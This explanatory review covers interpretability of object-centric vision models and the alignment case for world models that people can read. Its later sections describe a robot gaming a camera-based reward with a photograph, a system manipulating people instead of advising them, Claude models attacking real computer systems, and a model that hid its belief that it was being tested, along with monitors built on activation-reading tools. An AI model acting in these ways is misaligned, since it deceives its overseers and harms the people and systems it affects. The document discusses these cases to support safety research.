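A much stronger readout model can reveal what information the slots have lost. In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) connected several slot models to language models and trained each combination to answer questions about images. They did the same with DINOv2, which supplied 196 patch vectors per image, compared with seven slot vectors from the slot models. As a baseline, they replaced the image with random noise.

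With Phi2, a language model with about three billion weights, accuracy on GQA was 57.8% from patches, 53.2% from DINOSAURv2's slots and 38.2% from noise, so the slots kept about 77% of the patches' improvement over noise. The gap between slots and patches varied by task. When the model only had to say whether an object was present, slots scored 81.8% and patches 82.0%. On SugarCrepe, where it had to choose between a correct caption and an altered one, for example with two attributes swapped, slots scored 76.0% and patches 82.1%.

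With Qwen2, a larger language model with seven billion weights, GQA scores rose to 61.8% for patches and 56.3% for slots, but slots stayed just as far behind. In the experiments by Kapl and colleagues, a larger reader had let patches catch up with slots. Slots did not catch up here, which suggests that they lack some of the information. This evidence is only indirect, because the two language models differ in more than size.

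The training target may explain part of the loss. Singh and colleagues also built mFRESA, a slot model that learns to reconstruct pixels, DINOv2 features and edge directions together. It still has seven slots, but scored 53.9% with Phi2 and 58.3% with Qwen2.

This loss matters if an engineer adds slots to a finished network only to inspect it. If the robot's planner still works from the patches, it may rely on a detail that the slots have dropped.

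### Checking which slot gave the answer

A slot model may answer correctly without using its slots as intended. For example, when asked for the colour of a cube, it might answer "red" using some information about the cube in a background slot. Someone who inspected only the cube's slot would then have the wrong explanation for the answer.

Singh and colleagues designed a score to detect this, attribution-aware grounded accuracy (AwGA). For each question, they measure how strongly a small change in each slot would affect the answer. They select the K most influential slots, where K is the number of objects that the question concerns, and compare the slots' masks with the true outlines of those objects:

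AwGA = (1/N) Σᵢ correctᵢ × overlap(masks of top K slots, objects in question i)

Here correctᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area. Suppose the mask of the cube's slot overlaps the cube by 0.8. If that slot has the most influence on the answer "red", the question adds 0.8 to the sum. If the most influential slot is a background slot that overlaps the cube by 0.02, the question adds only 0.02. An older measure, grounded accuracy, would give 0.8 in both cases, because it depends on whether the model has outlined the cube and not on which slot it used.

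The table gives results with Phi2 on GQA images for which the researchers had made object masks. FT-DINOSAUR is a version of DINOSAUR that also fine-tunes the DINOv2 encoder.

| Slot model | Correct answers | Grounded accuracy | AwGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAURv2 | 66.3% | 32.4% | 11.9% |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 61.1% | 33.9% | 13.3% |
| SPOT | 64.1% | 38.5% | 12.8% |
| mFRESA | 67.6% | 39.2% | 13.9% |

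Wrong answers score zero, so dividing AwGA by accuracy gives the average overlap for correct answers alone. This average is about 0.2 for all four models. The same calculation for grounded accuracy gives 0.49 to 0.60. The models therefore outlined the relevant objects moderately well, but the slots that most influenced the answer mostly covered something else.

This is a reason not to assume that a model answers questions about an object from that object's slot. But the scores depend on how influence is estimated. When the researchers used integrated gradients instead, DINOSAURv2's AwGA fell from 11.9% to 7.9%, although the ranking of the models stayed similar. Both methods estimate a slot's influence without removing it, so the low scores could partly reflect poor estimates.

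Editing the slots would be more direct. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) demonstrates this in a model that generates images from slots, where changing the slots can remove, replace or add objects in everyday photographs. A similar test on the question-answering models would swap the cube's slot and check whether the reported colour changes. Singh and colleagues applied AwGA only to slot models, so their results don't show whether answers are easier to trace to the right slot than to the right patches.

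How well a model outlines objects is also a poor guide to how useful its object representations are. FT-DINOSAUR found objects in photographs better than DINOSAURv2, with an average overlap of 34.5% against 27.3%, but answered fewer questions correctly. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues had already found that segmentation scores did not reliably predict how well slot models answered questions.

### Cutting objects out before encoding them

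Slots may not be the best way to get one vector per object. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared slot models with segmentation networks, which learn to outline objects from images with the outlines already marked. On the crowded simulated scenes of MOVi-E, the best slot model's masks had a mean best overlap of 29.9%. HQES, a segmentation network trained on about 151,000 images, reached 63.8%, and SAM, trained on 11 million, reached 69.7%. Neither segmentation network had trained on MOVi-E. The comparison is unfair as a test of learning because the slot models had no outlines to learn from, but it is still relevant to an engineer who only wants separate objects.

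Rubinstein and colleagues then used the masks to cut out each object, placed it on a grey background and encoded it separately with CLIP. The cube's vector can't contain the ball's colour, because the ball's pixels aren't used to compute it. Slots don't guarantee this separation, since Brady and colleagues found information about other objects in them. However, the encoder has to run once per object, and relations between objects are lost unless another part of the system records them. The resulting vectors are also unlabelled, like any others.

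Separating objects made CLIP less dependent on backgrounds. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which birds often appear against misleading scenery, CLIP's accuracy on the hardest group of images was 83.6%. When the program classified whichever cut-out object gave the correct label the highest probability, accuracy rose to 92.1% with masks from FT-DINOSAUR and 96.0% with masks from HQES. With a method that chose the cut-out without using the label, the scores were only 83.8% and 86.8%, so choosing the relevant object was evidently harder than finding the objects.

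Cut-outs can also help to diagnose errors. CLIP recognises animals less well in unusual surroundings, by 15.0 points on the CounterAnimals dataset. Removing the surroundings with HQES masks reduced the gap to 8.5 points when the program used the correct label to choose the cut-out, and to 8.8 when it did not. More than half of the gap must therefore have another cause, and Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that the animals shown in unusual surroundings are themselves harder to recognise.

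### Named concepts for each object

A person who has found the cube's vector still has to work out what its numbers mean. Concept bottleneck models address this by turning an image into a list of concepts and predicting the answer from a weighted sum of them. If the concepts have names such as "fork" and "pelican", a person can read the list and see how much each one contributes to the answer.

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) applies this approach to individual objects. A detector finds the objects, a program crops each one, and CLIP is used to assign a short list of named concepts to each crop and to the whole image. In one example, the list for the whole image included a pelican, and the lists for the crops showed that there were two.

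The main test was COCOLogic, a set of photographs sorted by rules about which objects they contain. A model using only whole-image concepts scored 58.8%, and 60.0% when allowed as many active concepts as the object-based version. Adding objects detected by Mask R-CNN raised the score to 68.8%, but using SAM as the detector raised it only to 62.4%. Mask R-CNN had learned to detect the categories used in the rules, so much of the benefit may depend on a detector suited to the task.

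If the program adds the objects' concept lists together, the total no longer shows which concept belongs to which object. Keeping the lists separate preserves that link, but each object makes the input to the final step longer. Separate lists also generally lowered accuracy, so the most accurate version was not the easiest to trace. CLIP also produces unreliable concepts for some small crops, and the paper reports no test of whether people understand the object-based lists better.

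Other bottlenecks use slots. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) matches parts of each slot to stored concepts, which people can inspect and revise. *DDxBasis* (2026) adds slots to every layer of a frozen medical image network. Each slot represents a learned concept u with a region of the image and a presence gᵤ, and contributes to the score for diagnosis k:

scoreₖ = Σᵤ gᵤWᵤₖ + bₖ

The weights W can't be negative, so a concept can only add evidence. A concept with a presence of 0.8 and a weight of 2.5 adds 2.0 to the score. A doctor could trace the whole score to regions of the image, but would still have to work out what each concept means. The regions may also be misleading, because attention in the frozen network can bring information from elsewhere in the image into their patches.

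### What 377 people could understand

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understood six vision transformers, none of which had slots. Two had learned from labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, were foundation models, meaning large general-purpose networks.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from each network's final patch vectors. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs from different broad categories, they selected the three features that mattered most to a simple classifier's answer. Participants saw an artificial image designed to activate a feature strongly, along with nine photographs that activated it and heatmaps showing where.

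In the first task, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Colin and colleagues call this localizability. Let p be the share of pixels with lower activity than the clicked one, and m the share with activity below the average. The score is

0.5 × p/m, if p < m

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

Suppose the feature responds to wheels and 80% of the pixels have below-average activity. A click on a pixel more active than 95% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.20 = 0.875, while a click on a pixel more active than only 40% scores 0.25. A click on a pixel with average activity scores 0.5, whether the feature covers a small spot or half the picture.

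In the second task, participants described the feature in words and rated their confidence from one to five. The researchers used other networks to measure how well the descriptions fitted the images and how closely participants agreed. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants across the two tasks.

| Network | Localizability (out of 100) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
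|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained with labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained with labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The foundation models all did worse than ViT-B, the network of the same size trained with labels. DINOv2 had the lowest localizability and agreement but the highest confidence, so someone inspecting its features could feel sure they understood them and be wrong.

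Part of ViT-B's lead may come from the test. It used features chosen for their importance in classifying ImageNet photographs, a task close to what the label-trained networks had learned. A network trained to recognise traffic lights may well have a feature that covers a traffic light neatly. Features that matter for judging depth or planning a robot's movements might produce a different ranking.

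Networks that performed better on other tasks were not reliably easier to understand. Localizability had rank correlations of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy, −0.54 with segmentation and 0.12 with the test that Li and colleagues used for binding. None was statistically significant, but with only six networks, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. Even the correlation of −0.77 between segmentation and how well descriptions fitted the images was not significant. The binding result suggests that a network can represent which patches belong together without having features that people find easy to understand.

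### Locality as a predictor

The best predictor was locality, or how tightly a feature's activity is concentrated in one part of the image. For a heatmap x with n pixels, Colin and colleagues measured it as

H(x) = (√n − Σᵢ|xᵢ| / √(Σᵢxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

For a heatmap of four pixels, (1, 0, 0, 0) has a locality score of 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59, and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with how well people's descriptions fitted the images, and 0.82 with how closely those descriptions agreed with each other. The first correlation might arise because small targets are easier to click on, but that would not explain the two correlations involving descriptions.

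These correlations also come from only six networks, and the researchers did not make a network's features more local to test whether people then understood them better. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability, but the two networks also differ in other ways. Networks that grouped broad categories more as people do tended to have clearer features, but looking at the same parts of an image as people do was not reliably related to clarity. Similarity to people is therefore not enough to show that a network is readable. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that networks with stronger object structure predict people's reaction times better, but this does not show that people can read those networks more easily.

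The available evidence on whether convolution makes vision models easier to understand is inconclusive. Built-in structure could help because convolution keeps early features local and slots divide an image into regions. In an earlier study by Roland Zimmermann and colleagues, people chose which of two images would activate a neuron, and were right 83% of the time for a convolutional ResNet-50 and 80% for a ViT. Colin and colleagues repeated the test with example images that carried almost no information about the neuron. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for the ResNet and 53.6% for the ViT, apparently by ruling out the wrong image. Subtracting these baselines from the original scores leaves about 26 points for the ViT and 23 for the ResNet. This difference is too small to establish that transformers are easier to understand, but the correction removes the convolutional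 network's apparent advantage.

### People reading slots

Two studies have tested people on models with slots. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) presents BotCL, in which each slot represents the same concept in every image, such as a bird's head or wing. Between 20 and 30 people looked at the regions for each concept and chose phrases to describe them. On photographs of birds, they found a consistent element in 87.4% of cases, compared with 94.9% for regions marked by hand and 21.2% for random scribbles. Pairs of people chose exactly the same description 53.0% of the time for BotCL and 59.5% for the hand-marked regions.

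People could therefore make sense of the slots, but participants weren't shown features from a model without slots for comparison. A separate test on artificial shapes, without human participants, compared BotCL's slots with clusters found by k-means. The clusters were more likely to cover only one kind of shape (purity of 0.978 versus 0.744), but the slots gave much more accurate classifications (99.8% versus 74.7%).

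*Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration* (Teoh, Glocker and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. In its system, OCEAN, two small networks take turns choosing a slot and naming a class until they agree. A classifier sees only the chosen slots, and the corresponding objects serve as the explanation. A survey compared these explanations with those from standard tools that highlight influential parts of an image. People saw explanations for simulated scenes, guessed which class the model had predicted, and rated six statements, such as one about how easy the explanation was to interpret.

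| Explanation | Type of classifier | Correct guesses, flat shapes | Correct guesses, 3D scenes | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN | Slots | 100% | 100% | 4.5 |
| LIME | Convolutional | 92% | 100% | 4.0 |
| Grad-CAM | Convolutional | 73% | 96% | 3.8 |
| Gradient SHAP | Convolutional | 65% | 100% | 3.4 |
| Grad-CAM | Slots | 85% | 81% | 3.2 |

OCEAN did best, but the two Grad-CAM rows are more informative about slots because they apply the same explanation tool to different classifiers. People guessed better with the slot classifier for flat shapes and worse for 3D scenes, and they gave its explanations the lowest rating. Teoh and colleagues left LIME and SHAP explanations of the slot classifier out of the survey because they looked the same as those for the convolutional one. OCEAN's advantage therefore seems to come from basing each decision on a few visible objects,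 rather than simply from having slots. The paper does not state how many people took part, so even the large differences are hard to assess.

OCEAN was also less accurate. On the 3D scenes, it classified 70.2% correctly in a test without misleading patterns, compared with 83.5% for a ResNet and 86.7% for an ordinary slot classifier. Teoh and colleagues attribute some of its mistakes to slots that mix size, colour and shape. Because of this mixing, a person can see that OCEAN selected the cube but not which of its properties affected the classification.

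The explanation can leave out other objects too. The part of each network that selects slots processes all the slots before making its first choice, so an object that never appears in the explanation can affect which objects appear there and change the answer.

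## The safety case for world models that people can read, 2022 to 2026

OCEAN lets people follow one classification at a time. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, want to build advanced systems whose entire world model they can read. They have argued for this mostly in essays and comment threads on online forums, and have run few experiments of their own.

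### Rewarding the cube instead of the picture

Suppose engineers train a robot to put a red cube in a box, and reward it when a camera shows the cube inside. The reward depends only on the image, so the robot can earn it either by moving the cube or by holding a photograph of a cube in a box up to the camera. But the robot may well have an internal record of where the real cube is. If the engineers could find and read that record, they could base the reward on it.

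*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay from early 2023, extends this idea into a general plan. It argues that tools for reading and editing a system's world model would be enough for alignment, even if people couldn't read or edit its plans or values. People could retrain the system to aim at the right item in its world model. Or they could keep only the world model and train a new decision-maker on top of it, which would have none of the old one's goals.

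The plan assumes that a capable system keeps its knowledge in one place. For example, a system that plays chess against someone while arguing with them can use the argument to predict their moves only if knowledge from both tasks is combined somewhere. The essay concedes that the evidence from language models is mixed. After researchers edited one model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers about the tower reflected the change, but its answers about Rome did not mention the tower. The essay suggests that a unified model may appear only in more capable systems, which experiments on existing ones can't rule out. It also cites a theorem that an optimal decision-maker has to retain whatever information from its training data affects its best choice. A self-driving car, for instance, would need to learn about rain clouds but could ignore aeroplanes. The theorem does not specify where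 or in what form a system keeps this information.

The safety case also relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that the most efficient concepts are features of the world itself, so different learners should arrive at the same ones and people should recognise them. Othello-GPT gives the hypothesis some support, because people could understand its concepts of "mine" and "yours" once they thought to look for them.

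Finally, the essay predicts that world models will use a consistent format. A system's planner must be able to look up any concept in the world model, so all the concepts should follow the same conventions. Someone who worked out these conventions could then read the whole model. The spatial IDs in vision-language models are a small example, since one set of vectors marks location for many kinds of object. But a format that the rest of a network can use is not necessarily one that people can read, as Bau and colleagues showed by rotating a layer.

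### LeCun's separate modules

In June 2022 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed an architecture with a separate world model in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, s₀. An actor proposes a series of actions, and the world model predicts the state that would follow each one:

sₜ₊₁ = prediction(sₜ, actionₜ)

A cost module scores the predicted states, and the actor adjusts its proposal to reduce the total:

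total cost = Σₜ cost(sₜ)

Part of the cost is fixed by design, and part comes from a trained critic that estimates future costs. A short-term memory stores states, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. V-JEPA grew out of LeCun's proposal for the world model.

Suppose a robot can reach for a cube from the left or the right. The predicted penalties for the three steps are 1, 1 and 1 from the left, and 1, 1 and 6 from the right. The 6 is there because the model predicts that the arm will knock a ball off the table at the third step. An engineer can trace the robot's choice to go left to that prediction.

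In a forum discussion, one commenter argued that LeCun's design, which separates the world model from the actor, is easier to interpret than model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which action to take without separately predicting the consequences. The state vectors might still be hard to decode, but decoding a predicted outcome should be easier than inferring a goal from the activity of a network that outputs only actions. The commenter added that this holds only if the world model and actor remain separate after training, which LeCun assumes but does not defend.

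Others replied that the world model would still consist of unlabelled vectors, and that a module might learn to pursue aims of its own. Defenders answered that each module has a narrow job, and that people can reason about separately trained modules from how each was trained. That is a reason for optimism, but the routing weights in capsule networks also had a narrow job and did not do it after training. With LeCun's design, an engineer knows which vector should contain the predicted outcome, but still has to find out whether it does and what the vector means.

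### A world model written as a program

*Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025) proposes building a world model with no actor attached and writing it in a symbolic language. People would consult the model for knowledge, including how to make AI safe. Reading it would be like learning a huge piece of software and a new branch of physics, which is hard, but people know how to do it.

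People can hold only a few things in mind at once, but they can understand cells, economies and large programs by breaking them into parts and learning each part in terms of simpler ones. The agenda's proponents infer from this that the world can be described in steps that are each simple, given the earlier ones.

Such a description should also be short, because it states shared information only once. Suppose a scene contains ten identical cubes, and describing each one takes 100 symbols for its shape and ten for its position. Ten separate descriptions take 1,100 symbols, while defining "cube" once and listing ten positions takes about 200. A process that searches for short descriptions should therefore discover concepts such as "cube".

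To keep those concepts readable, the agenda would measure length in a language people already know, such as Python. A neural network is long when written in Python because every weight adds to the length. A chain of short definitions should take less code, and a reader could trace any term back to familiar ones.

This argument has gaps. No program can find the shortest description of arbitrary data, so the method would need a good approximation. Very short programs can also be cryptic, which is likely to be a nuisance, according to the agenda. And some human knowledge is not symbolic. Most of the adults Hermer and Spelke questioned about the white room could not report having used its shape. The agenda's answer is that a model need only be as understandable as people's own knowledge, but that standard may be weakest for knowledge of space.

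The agenda also faces Spelke's problem of how a learner picks out objects. The learning process needs many examples of the same thing to form an abstraction. But it needs prior knowledge of what things there are to recognise those examples in raw data, where the same pixels show different objects from one moment to the next. In September 2025 the agenda contained only preliminary ideas for resolving this circularity.

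A commenter who works on program induction, the automatic discovery of programs that explain data, thought the plan would need a revolution in that field. The reply was that new tools from outside a field can make a hard problem easier, as the car did for people trying to breed faster horses. The commenter answered that program induction researchers already use neural networks and hierarchical concepts, and did not see what the new tool was. Another commenter feared that such a powerful method would soon end up inside an agent. The proposed precaution is to share the key algorithms only with trusted people.

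### General rules for clearer models

Johannes C. Mayer is also trying to work out how a program could build a model of the world. His project, described in *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, looks for structure within states of the world, such as the concept "tree", and in the changes between them, such as grabbing an object. In the debate over this work, he compares possible rules for world models to the rule against "goto" in programming. Goto makes a program jump to another line, so a reader may have to search the whole program to see what happens next. Avoiding it makes programs easier to follow, whatever they do. Mayer thinks general constraints on the program that builds a world model could have a similar effect, without anyone specifying what the model should contain.

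There is now some evidence for this from vision, such as the tentative link that Colin and colleagues found between local features and human understanding. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, reports a larger effect. Cammarata had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with architectural changes that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. By his assessment, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixtures of unrelated ones.

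Nobody had chosen these changes for readability, so rules chosen for that purpose might do even better. But the essay is a working hypothesis, and a readable neuron is only the start of an explanation of what a network does. *I Can See Everything*, a review of the essay and its reception, calls the essay solid but overstated in places. In particular, the figures of 1.7% and about 90% interpretable neurons in language models are not directly comparable.

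### Too large to read

A model may have clear parts and still be too big for anyone to understand. One of Mayer's critics compared a convolutional network with 100 million weights to an equivalent program of five million lines, with a million meaningless variable names. The program would be slightly easier to read, but not enough to matter. Mayer's counterexample was clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. A neural network can learn to do this with Fourier transforms, which combine waves, but the usual Python program is far easier to understand. The critic replied that the Python program has no unlabelled numbers, and that nothing so simple could recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object.

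In 2006, Shane Legg published a proof that predictors able to handle more complex data must themselves be more complex, which seems to make it even harder to build world models that people can read. The reply in the discussion of the standalone agenda was that Wikipedia is also far too complex to hold in one's head, yet people can find the article they need.

That answer works for someone who knows what to look up, such as an engineer who wants the position of the cube. It is less helpful to someone who has to establish that a model contains nothing dangerous. They would have to check every article, so they would need another program to do the search and a reason to trust that program.

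### Information outside the labelled parts

Looking up the right entry in a world model is also not enough if the system relies on a different entry. Designers might give the model a labelled module for people, but a model that learns from unlabelled data could represent people in its other modules too. Information has leaked in this way in vision models, through the padding in convolutional networks and between the slots of object-centric models.

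A commenter on the 2023 essay described a stronger arrangement, in which people first build and understand a world model, then train a new decision-maker that never receives raw data and learns only from simulations run by that model. The decision-maker's choices then can't depend on information that the model lacks. But it also loses any useful detail that the model omits, which is how the slot models that answered questions about photographs lost some accuracy. The people who approved the model would also have to understand all of it, which gets harder as the model grows.

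### Advice and manipulation

The most serious objection is that people could read a system's world model and still not find what matters for safety. Mayer's critic gave the example of the difference between advising someone and manipulating them. The words, the people and the room might be the same in both cases, and knowing whether the system stores its knowledge as a graph or as attention patterns would not help tell advice from manipulation.

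Mayer answered that someone who knew how concepts were stored could work out the fewest concepts a task needed and withhold the rest. A planner designing a solar cell would then have no access to concepts about human psychology. The critic doubted that this would last. Designing a better solar cell takes money and laboratories, which people control, so knowledge of people is useful even for that task. A system that can learn about cars by watching a street can also learn about pedestrians the same way.

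Commenters on the 2023 essay had disagreed in a similar way. One was very optimistic about finding "chair" in a world model and very pessimistic about finding "human values". Another pointed out that a model may contain several concepts that roughly match a human one, and that training affects which ones it learns. The essay also lists alternative targets that might be easier to find than human values, such as a system's willingness to accept correction.

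How much this objection matters depends on the system. For a robot arm working near people, much of what could go wrong involves shapes and positions, such as a hand in the path of a blade, so a readable spatial model would help even if it contained nothing about anyone's intentions. It would help very little for a system that gives advice.

### Reading ordinary models after training

The alternative is to let a model learn its own representations and develop better tools for reading them. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, hopes for one such tool, dictionaries of features, rose in 2023 and fell over the next two years, partly because attempts to use these dictionaries for tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic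 Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems.

Anthropic's team has made a similar change. It used to aim to explain all of a network's mechanisms in terms of interpretable components, but this has proved difficult. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason for the urgency is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Another is that Claude models have attacked real computer systems, and investigators need to know what reasoning led to a model's actions.

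One of the newer tools translates a language model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a vector of activity in words, and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description. The pair is scored on how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods. Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on tools that turn activity into text, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

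Checks of this kind are essential. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using standard statistics, found apparent responses. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. The labels in a model designed to be readable would need to be tested the same way.

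Tools for reading ordinary models already work, though imperfectly, on systems people use, while the standalone world model is still a plan. This advantage is smaller for vision models. A natural language autoencoder starts as a copy of the model it describes, so that model must be able to generate text. DINOv2 and V-JEPA can't, so a separate language model would have to learn to describe their activations. Like a depth decoder added afterwards, it could supply details that the activations don't contain.
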